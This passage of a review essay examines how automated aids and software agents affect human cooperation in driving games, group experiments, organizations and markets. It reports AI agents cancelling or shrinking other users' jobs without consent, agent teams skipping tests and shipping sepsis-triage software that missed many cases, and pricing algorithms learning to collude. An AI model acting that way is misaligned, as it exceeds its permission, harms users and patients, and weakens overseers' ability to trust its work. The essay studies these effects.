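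### When turn-taking would have paid

The cars with both aids are a better test of whether money explains the result. Their automatic swerve was designed to be slower than a manual one, so *c*\* was larger than *c* and taking turns was again the most profitable pattern. Without messages, drivers gave way about as often as with braking alone. But they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, with or without messages, compared with 24.7% for manual drivers who had messages.

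Shirado and colleagues suggest that people with automatic steering stop seeing the encounter as a shared problem. A simpler explanation is that the aid reduces what drivers lose when they fail to cooperate. With *c*\* = 8 in the example, two drivers who both go straight get 2 points each instead of crashing, so each has less to fear from the other.

The comparison is also fragile, because each combination of aids and messages had only 15 pairs. Turn-taking occurred in 37 of 150 rounds (24.7%), which as few as four pairs could have produced. None of the 30 pairs with automatic steering alone took turns, which is much stronger evidence.

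### After the aid is switched off

In a further experiment with 30 pairs, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off after the fifth round and told the drivers. People quickly stopped giving way once it was on. When it was switched off, they kept driving and communicating much as before, and did not give way significantly more than the researchers would have expected with it still on.

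This suggests that a habit formed with an aid can persist after the aid is removed, but five rounds are too few to show how long it lasts. The 15 pairs who lost the aid also never had a reason to develop turn-taking, so they had no earlier pattern to return to. People who had been courteous drivers for years might recover faster.

### Physical and virtual cars

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* compares the robot cars with a virtual copy of the same road. It covers 120 pairs, half of them with automatic steering. These are the results for the pairs without it:

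| Share of rounds | Virtual cars | Physical cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, no messages | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| Crashes, with messages | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| Pair took turns, no messages | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Pair took turns, with messages | 17.3% | 24.7% |

People crashed less when they knew the cars were real, and messages helped them take turns much more. With automatic steering, no pair took turns in either setting, and crashes were much rarer.

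Drivers' comments fit this pattern. One with automatic steering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while one without it wrote, "We took turns staying on the road."

The loss of turn-taking also occurred with virtual cars, so it doesn't depend on physical robots. The physical half of the paper adds less because it may share data with the 2023 publication. The results are almost the same, and the paper cites a study plan registered in 2022. The two publications therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

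### From a bot to the next person

In the robot-car experiments, the automation was part of each driver's own car. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments, with 4,171 participants in total, on what happens when people deal with a separate machine and then meet someone new.

Each participant first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a person. Every first partner was actually a program that always cooperated, always refused, chose at random, or played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the participant's previous choice. Participants then played ten rounds with a new partner, who was nearly always a real person. The deception let the researchers compare a "bot" and a "person" that behaved identically.

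People cooperated less with the new person if they had just played with a bot. They cooperated more if the first partner, bot or supposed person, had played tit for tat or always cooperated. The table converts the estimates from the second experiment into percentages, assuming that people would cooperate half the time after playing with a supposed person who chose at random.

| First partner's behaviour | After a supposed person | After a bot |
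|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 43% |
| Always cooperated | 62% | 54% |
| Tit for tat | 66% | 59% |

A bot that reciprocates can therefore leave people more cooperative than a person who behaves erratically, though less cooperative than a person who reciprocates. In the second experiment, however, the benefit had faded by about the fifth round after tit for tat and by the third after a partner who always cooperated. After playing with partners who always refused, participants began the next game normally, then cooperated less as it went on.

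The second experiment is more convincing. In the first, people who had played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was also a machine, which could explain why they cooperated less. The researchers had also paired people with the same experience, so two participants who had just met an uncooperative bot could make each other less cooperative. In the second experiment they paired people at random, and the overall difference in suspicion disappeared. Having played with a bot still clearly reduced cooperation, though by less than in the first.

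Lower empathy explained part of the effect. People told to expect a bot reported less empathy for their partner before the game began, and those with less empathy later cooperated less with the new person. Harrell and Traeger can't rule out other explanations, such as people finding a human partner confusing after a bot they thought was predictable. Everyone in the experiments played a first game, so the results show that a bot is a worse first partner than a supposed person, but not that playing with a bot is worse than not playing at all.

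### From ten rounds to real roads and workplaces

Strangers on a motorway rarely meet again, so they can't take turns as the robot-car drivers did. Courtesy on motorways depends more on people treating strangers well because other strangers do the same. Harrell and Traeger's experiments are closer to this situation because the second partner is new. Colleagues meet repeatedly, so the ten-round games match workplaces better in that respect, but colleagues also have reputations to protect and can discuss a problem at length.

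Drivers also have more ways to communicate than two fixed messages. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes merging as a quick, continuous negotiation in which drivers use their cars' movements as well as horns and signals. An aid that interferes with one of these channels may leave the others usable.

Low stakes probably made people much bolder. A crash cost a robot-car driver at most $1.50, so it made sense to accelerate towards an oncoming car and trust the software. The game would become chicken again if automatic steering failed once in a hundred times and a driver lost 1,000 points in a crash. With *c*\* = 5, going straight at a driver who also goes straight would then be worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −5, while swerving would be worth 4. Automatic steering is therefore unlikely to make people drive head-on at each other on real roads, though it might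 make them less considerate where a mistake would only dent a bumper.

Giving both drivers the same aid also hid a possible conflict. If only one car steers away automatically, the other driver can exploit it like any car that always yields. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022) warn in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* that people who exploit safety-first systems this way can increase the risk for everyone. Encounters between cars with and without such aids would be common while the aids are still spreading.

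The robot-car task took only about 18 minutes, whereas some driving customs are shared by a whole town. In the "Pittsburgh left", for example, drivers let an oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light changes. An established custom might survive an aid that stops two strangers from developing a new one. It could also erode too slowly for such a short experiment to detect.

### Aids that support a decision and aids that replace it

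Shirado and colleagues conclude that automatic braking helped because it supported people's decisions, while automatic steering did harm because it replaced those decisions. The results fit this explanation, but the aids also changed the cars' speeds and the drivers' payoffs, which could also explain the results.

Automatic braking also briefly takes control from the driver. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, drivers kept their sense of control when emergency braking did what they were already trying to do. The more important difference may be that after automatic braking stops two cars nose to nose, the drivers still decide who goes first, whereas automatic steering determines this for them.

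When an AI suggests messages during a conversation, it can leave that kind of decision to the people talking. *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (Shirado, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs chatted with help from the language model GPT-4 before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Some people received suggestions based on their own survey answers, while others received suggestions that took account of whether the two people belonged to the same group. The group-based suggestions changed how people expressed themselves but not what they said.

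Software that takes over a driver's decision could be designed to cooperate. The steering aid protected each car separately, so both cars left the road and neither used the clear lane between them. Software designed for the pair could send only one car off the road each time and alternate which one, earning each driver the 7 points that turn-taking provides. None of these experiments tested such an aid. Drivers would get the material benefit of reciprocity without having to be considerate, and they might still lose the habit of giving way when they had to drive without the aid.

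## Software agents in human groups and organizations

A few automated cars can smooth the traffic around them, so a few well-designed software agents might do something similar for a committee, a shared budget or a company. The comparison holds only if the new setting meets five conditions, and traffic itself meets some of them better than others.

| Premise | How well traffic meets it |
|---|---|
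| Each agent affects its neighbours, and the effects spread | Well on a ring, but only over a short distance on a highway. |
| Everyone loses from the instability | Well for stop-and-go waves, which cost every driver fuel. Less well for route choice, where some drivers gain when others take the long road. |
| Human responses are stable enough to plan for | Partly. Drivers in a simulator learned to resist a pushy car. |
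| The agent's objective matches the group's welfare | Only with careful design. A slightly wrong target speed brought the wave back on the ring. |
| People gain little by exploiting the agent | Unclear. Drivers leave Waymo's cars less room, but they may simply be judging the cars' braking correctly. |

Laboratory games are a good way to test the argument because researchers can make some premises true by design and check whether the others hold.

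### Three bots in a network of twenty

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), 4,000 people played a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours and could change it at any time, but saw only the colours of directly linked players. The group won when no two linked players had the same colour. Each player earned a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as the group took longer and was lost after five minutes. All the players wanted the same result, so none had a reason to exploit the others.

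In most of the networks, three bots took the place of three people. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot followed a greedy rule: switch to the colour least common among its neighbours, or stay put if it already had that colour. Some bots also picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions or random ones. These are the results for the best-connected positions:

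| Who held the three positions | Games solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 of 30 | 232.4 s |
| Greedy bots | 12 of 20 | 170.6 s |
| Bots with 10% randomness | 17 of 20 | 103.1 s |
| Bots with 30% randomness | 10 of 20 | 298.1 s |
| Fixed colours from a correct solution | 18 of 20 | 133.1 s |

The bots with 10% randomness cut the median time by 55.6%. They did about as well as the fixed colours, which the researchers could choose only because they had solved the whole network in advance.

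This was the only one of nine combinations of randomness and position that clearly beat the all-human groups (*p* = 0.015). If bots made no difference, nine independent tests would produce a result that strong about one time in eight. But a test of all the conditions together also showed a difference. The all-human games are consistent with the result too, since people solved them most often when the best-connected players occasionally chose a colour that looked wrong locally.

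### Why a little randomness helped

Suppose linked players A and B are both green. A's other neighbours are C, who is orange, and D, who is purple, so A will clash with somebody whatever colour A picks. B is stuck in the same way with two other neighbours. Neither can have fewer clashes by switching, so the clash may last until time runs out. If A switches to orange at random, A stops clashing with B but starts clashing with C. If C's only other neighbour is green, C can then switch to purple, and all the clashes are gone.

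A greedy bot never makes that first move. A bot with 10% randomness makes a random choice about every 15 seconds, which gives its neighbours time to sort out any new clash. At 30%, it does so every 5 seconds. In the experiment, greedy bots in the best-connected positions reduced the number of clashes but made the deadlocked ones last longer. Bots with 30% randomness shortened the deadlocked clashes but increased the total number. Only the bots with 10% randomness reduced both the number of clashes and the length of the deadlocked ones.

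Well-connected people near these bots also became more willing to try a colour that looked wrong, and deadlocks got shorter even between people who had no link to a bot. Bots in the least-connected positions had little influence on the network.

The most helpful bot was therefore not the most predictable one. If a bot always followed the greedy rule, anyone who knew the rule and could see the bot's neighbours could have predicted its every move. The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours. Unpredictability did little harm in this game because players saw each new colour at once and lost only a few seconds if they guessed wrong, whereas a wrong guess in a game of chicken can cause a crash. The remedy is also the opposite of the one for traffic waves, because a deadlocked group needs someone to disturb it, while a line of traffic needs someone to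 stop passing a disturbance on.

The effect of the bots' randomness did not depend on secrecy either. In a further experiment, 340 people knew which players were bots, and their solution times did not differ significantly from those of people who did not know.

Variety can also help AI agents coordinate with each other. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine AI agents, with no people, that could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, Sol, groups completed 6.00 jobs on average when the agents received no number, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The different numbers probably stopped identical agents from all making the same choice. They had no effect on another model, Haiku, which always chose the same option.

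### Changing who is connected to whom

Groups often fail because individuals gain by not contributing. The colouring game left out this temptation, but Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied it in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, with 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. A few players could then cut or add a link.

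In most groups, each person also had a link to one bot. The bots in the table always cooperated, and they gave people extra chances to change their links.

| What the bots offered | People cooperating in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random changes of links | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New links to people who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting links to people who had not cooperated | 60.4% | 79.4% |

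Bots that cooperated but offered no changes to people's links did not stop the decline in cooperation, and neither did bots that played tit for tat. Offering people new links to cooperators attached selfish players to generous ones, who then had to pay for them. People were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours refused to, and cutting links to those neighbours removed that discouragement.

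Each condition had only eight groups, and the groups in the last row happened to start low. But they finished well above the average starting level of 68.2%, so recovery from a bad start can't explain the whole rise.

In another eight groups, a single bot with five links raised cooperation. It first offered people the chance to drop uncooperative neighbours. Once all of a person's neighbours were cooperating, it offered a link to another cooperator instead. It made this second offer more than half the time, although the same offer had damaged cooperation when bots made it from the start. An agent would therefore have been wrong to assume that people always respond to an offer in the same way.

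The method is also a form of ostracism. A workplace agent that steered colleagues away from people who don't help might isolate someone who is ill or overloaded. Employees also can't always choose whom they work with.

### When agents carry part of the load

People may do less themselves when an agent helps. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested this with groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing everything.

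Groups of six people reached the target in 8 of 12 games (66.7%), and groups of three people and three agents reached it in 11 of 16 (68.8%). The agents made no clear difference to success, but they did change how people contributed. People in successful mixed groups gave the maximum more often after the second round than people in successful all-human groups, but they also more often gave nothing, so the burden was shared less evenly.

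People also misjudged whether humans or agents contributed more. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought the humans had contributed more, but the agents had contributed slightly more. In the successful groups, the agents contributed about 8% more than the people, yet almost half the people thought the humans had contributed more.

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) simulated longer adaptation in *The art of compensation*, with no human participants. Simulated players copied whichever strategy earned more. In the paper's simplified one-round game, contributing costs a share *c* of a player's money, and a group that misses the target loses everything with probability *r*. A contribution pays only if the chance that it decides the outcome is greater than *c*/*r*, which is about 11% when *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.9. If the agents always reach the target by themselves,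 that chance is zero, so a player who contributes only loses money.

At high risk, the simulated players contributed when the agents rarely did and stopped when the agents contributed reliably. Groups of three players and three agents did worse when the agents' reliability was between these extremes, because the players had cut back before the agents were reliable enough. The simulation somewhat exaggerates this danger because its agents either all contribute or all refuse. The human experiment only partly supports the finding. People in mixed groups kept more money on average, but some gave more than before.

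A single agent may also have almost no effect. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three people and one bot. Each player had 100 tokens a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.5 and shared them equally among the four players. A bot that gave everything therefore earned each person 37.5 tokens more per round than one that gave nothing, yet the bot's strategy barely changed what people contributed. Labelling the bot an AI instead of a human changed contributions by less than 5 tokens.

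Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done. This may explain why they didn't exploit it, whereas many Americans did exploit bots in Karpus and colleagues' games, where the partner's choice was obvious. The experiment had only about 13 groups for each combination of label and strategy, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of strategy.

### One agent for everybody, or one each

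Many organizations may end up with one AI agent per employee, all drawing on the same budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinator serving every user. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for software changes, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placing a joint order or booking. The users were all simulated, so the results show how the agents coordinated but not how people would adapt to them.

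The table gives average scores for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value, and the third shows how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who made way.

| | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
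|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Only part of this gap comes from conflicting aims, although it resembles the gap between selfish routing and the system optimum. The coordinator could also see every user's request. In the joint orders, the agent that placed the order received the special request in at least 94% of cases but often checked out before reading it. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the block.

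Other failures were more like a bystander problem. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value let teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's score from 71% to 95%, also above the coordinator's. A central agent is therefore not always necessary, but the remedies differed between settings.

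As with average travel time, the total can improve while some individuals lose out. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A shared objective doesn't solve the problem either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents on the same tasks. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and no people took part. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

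The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 synthetic patient records, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100, or $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

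Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a single agent therefore doesn't reliably show how a team will behave, and neither does testing a team on a different task.

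Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4, a reduction of 84%, once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The reduction alone doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because teams that test less may differ in other ways. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

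The tests of remedies provide stronger evidence, because the researchers chose which teams received them. Making one programmer agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, closed much of the gap. Adding a written safety specification from the manager agent worked most reliably. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Reviewing each part can miss a failure of the whole program, much as testing one car at a time can miss string instability.

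### How staff anticipate and check agents

There is much less field evidence on people who work beside such agents, and research on what they actually do has only begun. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, come closest to the situation of a driver beside an automated car. They studied an agent that acted on its own initiative in several teams at a large technology company. Problems arose over the unwritten rules of working together, over what kind of colleague the agent was, and over how much trust and control people should give it. Unwritten rules are hard to put into an agent's objective, and colleagues may notice a rule only when the agent breaks it. The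 study is good evidence that these problems occur, but its interviews and observations can't show how often or whether the teams did better overall. <br>

Checking finished work is a separate skill from predicting what an agent will do next. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), employees of a large technology firm judged an agent's completed work from a record of its steps. They had all used agents before, so newcomers might find the task harder.

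In *CoworkerBench* (2026), an AI assistant did most or all of the work on 96 of 173 simulated workdays. Eighteen people caught a mistake in its work, and only two would have trusted an AI to do such a day's work unchecked. So people relied heavily on the assistant while believing it needed checking. The figures don't show how many mistakes they missed.

The same benchmark compared people with eleven AI agents working alone. On average, the agents led by 26 percentage points on technical checks but by only 1 point on checks of discretion and fairness. The best agent was far ahead of people on both. For a typical agent, though, technical skill is a poor guide to how well it will handle a confidential message or divide work fairly.

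How people adapt to an agent may also depend on its role in the organization. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) distinguishes workplace systems that assist, systems that decide, and systems that in effect manage because their output becomes the default that people organize their work around. An employee can ignore a poor suggestion from an assistant, but has to justify every departure from a system that colleagues and supervisors expect everyone to follow.

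### What changes in an organization

Effects spread in organizations because one person's output is another's input. But they follow reporting lines, shared files and friendships rather than a single lane of traffic, so it is harder to know where an agent would help. The colouring game suggests that an agent's position could matter as much as the rule it follows.

Shared losses are less common than on the ring. A delayed project may hurt the company as a whole but help a department that wants the same budget. The conflict is even sharper with trading and pricing agents, because one side's loss is often the other's profit. In an organization, the agent's objective has to settle such conflicts, and "the good of the company" does not determine whose project should wait. That decision belongs to someone who has the authority to make it and is accountable for it.

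Exploitation could also be easier than on the road, because lying to a scheduling agent carries no risk of a crash. Suppose a coordinator has room for two of four jobs, worth 10, 8, 3 and 2. If requests are honest, it picks the first two, for a total of 18. If everyone calls their job urgent and the coordinator can't tell them apart, it picks two at random, and the average total falls to 11.5. The simulated users in *Worse Together* did not learn to exaggerate like this, so the coordinator's advantage in the simulation may be larger than it would be among real colleagues.

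The weakest premise is that human responses stay stable. Tasks vary, so a habit that people form around an agent in one project may be wrong in the next. An agent's help can also change the habits it depends on, as automatic steering did when it ended turn-taking between drivers. Feedback is also slow. Drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' experiment had 36 encounters to learn how a car behaved. In a company, 36 encounters with an agent would take about eight months if they happened weekly, and nine years if they happened only in quarterly budget rounds. By then the company would probably have replaced the agent several times.

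System-optimizing agents are therefore best suited to narrow, repeated tasks with quick results, such as dividing up overnight computing time. Staff can see each morning whose jobs ran, learn the agent's rule and complain if it is unfair. An agent that allocates promotions or research funding offers none of these safeguards, even if its designers mean equally well.

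## Software agents in markets

A wave-damping car can save fuel for strangers, but a trading agent usually works for one investor or firm, and its profit often comes from the people on the other side of its trades. Predictability helps drivers follow the car ahead more safely and helps people work near a robot. In a market, it can cost an investor a lot of money, because traders who know what the investor will do can profit at the investor's expense. So at least three of the five premises behind the comparison with traffic fail in markets: losses are not shared, the agent's objective is not the group's welfare, and other people gain by exploiting the agent.

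Algorithms accounted for more than 70% of US stock trading volume in 2011, according to an estimate cited by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues in *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*.

### What an anticipated order costs

Suppose a fund has to sell 8 shares quickly. A rival also holds 8 shares and wants to end up with 10. The price starts at 116, falls by 1 for each share sold and rises by 1 for each share bought.

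If the rival doesn't know about the sale, the fund sells while the price falls from 116 to 108. It gets 112 a share on average, or 896 in total. The rival then buys 2 shares, which lifts the price to 110.

If the rival does know, it sells its own 8 shares at the same time. The price now falls to 100, and both sellers get an average of only 108. Once the fund has finished, the rival buys 10 shares as the price climbs back to 110.

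| | Rival doesn't know | Rival anticipates the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 108 | 100 |
| Final price | 110 | 110 |
| Fund receives | 896 | 864 |
| Rival's net cost of ending with 10 shares | 218 | 186 |

The fund loses 32 and the rival gains 32. The set-up comes from Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005). *Predatory Trading* uses its title term for trading that exploits, or even causes, another investor's need to sell. The temporary drop to 100 is a danger to everyone else. If it pushes another fund past a loss limit, that fund has to sell too, and the rival can exploit that sale as well.

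Being predictable does not always hurt the seller. If several rivals have plenty of spare money, each wants to buy before the others do, so announcing a sale attracts buyers. In the model, with one seller and two rivals, the rivals buy immediately if each trader holds less than half of its maximum, and otherwise sell first. Competition among predators also limits the damage. In another example in the paper, the price falls about 3.3 points below its final level when two traders prey on one, but only about 0.3 points when 18 prey on nine with the same total holdings.

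### What people do when they expect an algorithm

Economists study price bubbles in a standard laboratory market that Smith, Suchanek and Williams introduced in 1988. *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015) used a version in which six people traded an asset for 15 rounds. After each round, a share paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 units with equal probability, or 24 on average. It was therefore worth 15 × 24 = 360 units at the start and 24 less after every round. Participants had these values on a printed sheet, yet prices in such markets usually climb far above the true value and then crash.

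Farjam and Kirchkamp tested whether people trade differently just because they think an algorithm might be present. They told group A that all the traders were human. They told groups B and C that an algorithm might be trading, without saying in which of the two groups. Only group C had one, so comparing groups A and B isolates the effect of expectation. Everyone also saw the same word cloud, made from earlier participants' descriptions of how an algorithm would trade, so general information about algorithms can't explain any difference between them.

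Bubbles were clearly smaller in group B. The researchers put the odds that the expectation reduced them at 20,000 to 1, which is probably too confident. Each group had only 12 markets, and the statistical model allowed for differences between markets in average price but not in bubble size. All the participants were men, most of them students, in one German laboratory. After trading, only 13 of the 72 people in group B thought an algorithm had taken part, so either a slight suspicion is enough to shrink bubbles or the suspicion faded.

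One possible explanation is that people expect algorithms to be rational and so have less hope of selling them an overpriced share. Another is that people are calmer when they trade with machines. The experiment can't separate the two.

Later studies cast doubt on the effect. *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?* (Jacob Leal and Hanaki, 2018) tested what happens when people suspect that an algorithm is market making (continually offering to buy and to sell) or spoofing (placing orders it intends to cancel, to mislead others about demand). *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets* (Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat, 2023) studied programs that profit from price differences. According to *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues), both studies contradict Farjam and Kirchkamp, and in the second, announcing a possible algorithm did not change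 the quality of prices. People's reaction may depend on what they think the algorithm does, since someone who suspects spoofing has good reason to trust prices less.

When algorithms actually trade, their strategy strongly affects bubbles. Farjam and Kirchkamp describe a 2013 experiment by Akiyama and colleagues in which no bubbles formed when one person traded with five programs and knew that the programs bought and sold only at the true value. *Emotions in hybrid financial markets* (Cominelli, Rho and colleagues, 2024) used programs that imitated inexperienced traders. Markets with more of these programs had larger bubbles, even though the people in them had milder emotional reactions. The study had only 72 participants and three all-human markets, but it counts against the idea that calmer traders are enough to prevent a bubble.

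### When people choose their own robots

In most of these experiments the researchers controlled the algorithms, but Asparouhova and colleagues (2024) let the participants control them. They ran 17 sessions with 137 people in much the same kind of market. In four sessions everyone traded by hand. In the other 13, people could also launch a simple robot, choosing its price, whether it bought or sold, and whether it posted offers or waited to accept someone else's.

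Trading through robots did not reliably bring prices closer to the true value. The researchers had expected it to, because choosing a strategy in advance would make people think harder. On average, prices were 1.79 experimental dollars away from the true value with manual trading and between 1.61 and 2.09 away with robots, depending on the rules for using them. None of the differences was statistically significant. For the first ten of the 15 periods, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was wider with robots, which makes trading more expensive.

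Sudden price jumps were also more frequent with robots, but the increase was statistically significant only in the sessions that penalized people for not launching one. Many of the problems occurred early. In the first period of one session, participants kept stopping and replacing their robots, so they launched 35 in total even though only five ran at any one time. Trades that involved a manual order were less likely to be part of a crash, and people who combined a robot with manual trading earned more.

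The study had only four manual sessions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But it qualifies Farjam and Kirchkamp's result, because everyone in this study knew that robots might be trading and large bubbles still formed. A robot that buys at whatever price its owner chooses will buy into a bubble if the owner expects prices to keep rising.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and focused on one investor's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) values the sale at over $4 billion and stresses that there was no single culprit.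 Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers.

The investor used an algorithm to sell the contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and took 20 minutes. High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers (CNNMoney, 2010). As trading volume rose, the algorithm sold faster.

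This rule treats volume as a sign that the market can absorb more, which is a mistake if fast traders are passing the same contracts to one another. Suppose other business amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the algorithm sells changes hands *m* times in total before the next minute. Its sales then follow

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + *m* × this minute's sales).

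If *m* is 5, each extra contract sold leads to 0.45 more in the next minute, and sales settle at about 1,640 a minute. If *m* is 12, each leads to 1.08 more, and sales keep growing until the order is complete. These illustrative numbers show how a rule that is harmless on a quiet day can cause its own sales to keep growing when traders resell quickly. The algorithm did not slow down when the price fell.

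The growth condition resembles string instability, in which each car passes on a slightly larger disturbance than it received. In both cases, a rule that seems reasonable becomes dangerous because of how others respond to it. But the likeness is limited, since the wave on the ring grew from tiny differences in speed, while the crash involved a $4 billion sale on a bad day for the market. Thousands of traders also see the same price at once, whereas a driver responds mainly to the car ahead. Traders can stop trading, which removes the buyers who were absorbing the shock. Some traders also profit from a crash, but no driver on the ring gained from the wave.

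The May 2010 account is also weak evidence about *similar* algorithms, because it centres on one unusual selling program. The 1987 stock market crash is a better example. Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote the official report on the crash, which describes many institutions selling mechanically as prices fell, under a strategy called portfolio insurance. Other firms sold because they expected these sales, and their own selling triggered more mechanical selling.

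### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Algorithms can also harm people by being too stable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). A Q-learning program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. After each round, it moves the score of the price it chose partway towards the sum of the profit it just earned and the discounted best score available in the next situation. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices.

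They kept prices high through punishment. If one seller cut its price, the other cut its own for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at the high price. One can earn 15 in a round by undercutting the other, but it then earns only 5 in each of the next three rounds, while prices are low. Over the four rounds, it earns 30 by undercutting, compared with 40 if it keeps the high price. Much the same reciprocity helps drivers share a narrow road, but here it makes customers pay higher prices.

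Evidence suggests that something similar can happen in real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set prices. After adoption, profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This is fairly strong evidence that the software weakened competition, because better forecasts of demand should have helped stations without competitors too.

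More recent evidence points the other way. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* describes research by Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao, who repeated nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon. Prices fell in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options. PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn’t the Enemy Consumers Think It Is* traces this to advertising. Sellers bid for prominent places in the search results and build the cost into their prices, so if their algorithms learn to stop outbidding one another, costs fall and shoppers can gain. The two studies are compatible, because the effect on prices depends on whether the algorithms avoid competing for customers or for advertising space.

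Competition law has trouble with software that reaches high prices without any agreement. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* reports that in August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had broken the law by using the same pricing software, because there was no other evidence of an agreement between them. A New York law signed in October 2025 goes further and bans landlords from relying on software that pools competitors' data, according to Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis*. Neither the ruling nor the law clearly covers programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, which observed only each other's prices.

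### Markets made up of language models

People increasingly consult language models about money. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their finances, and 37% of those users had used it for investment research and recommendations. If many investors rely on a few models, they could make similar trades.

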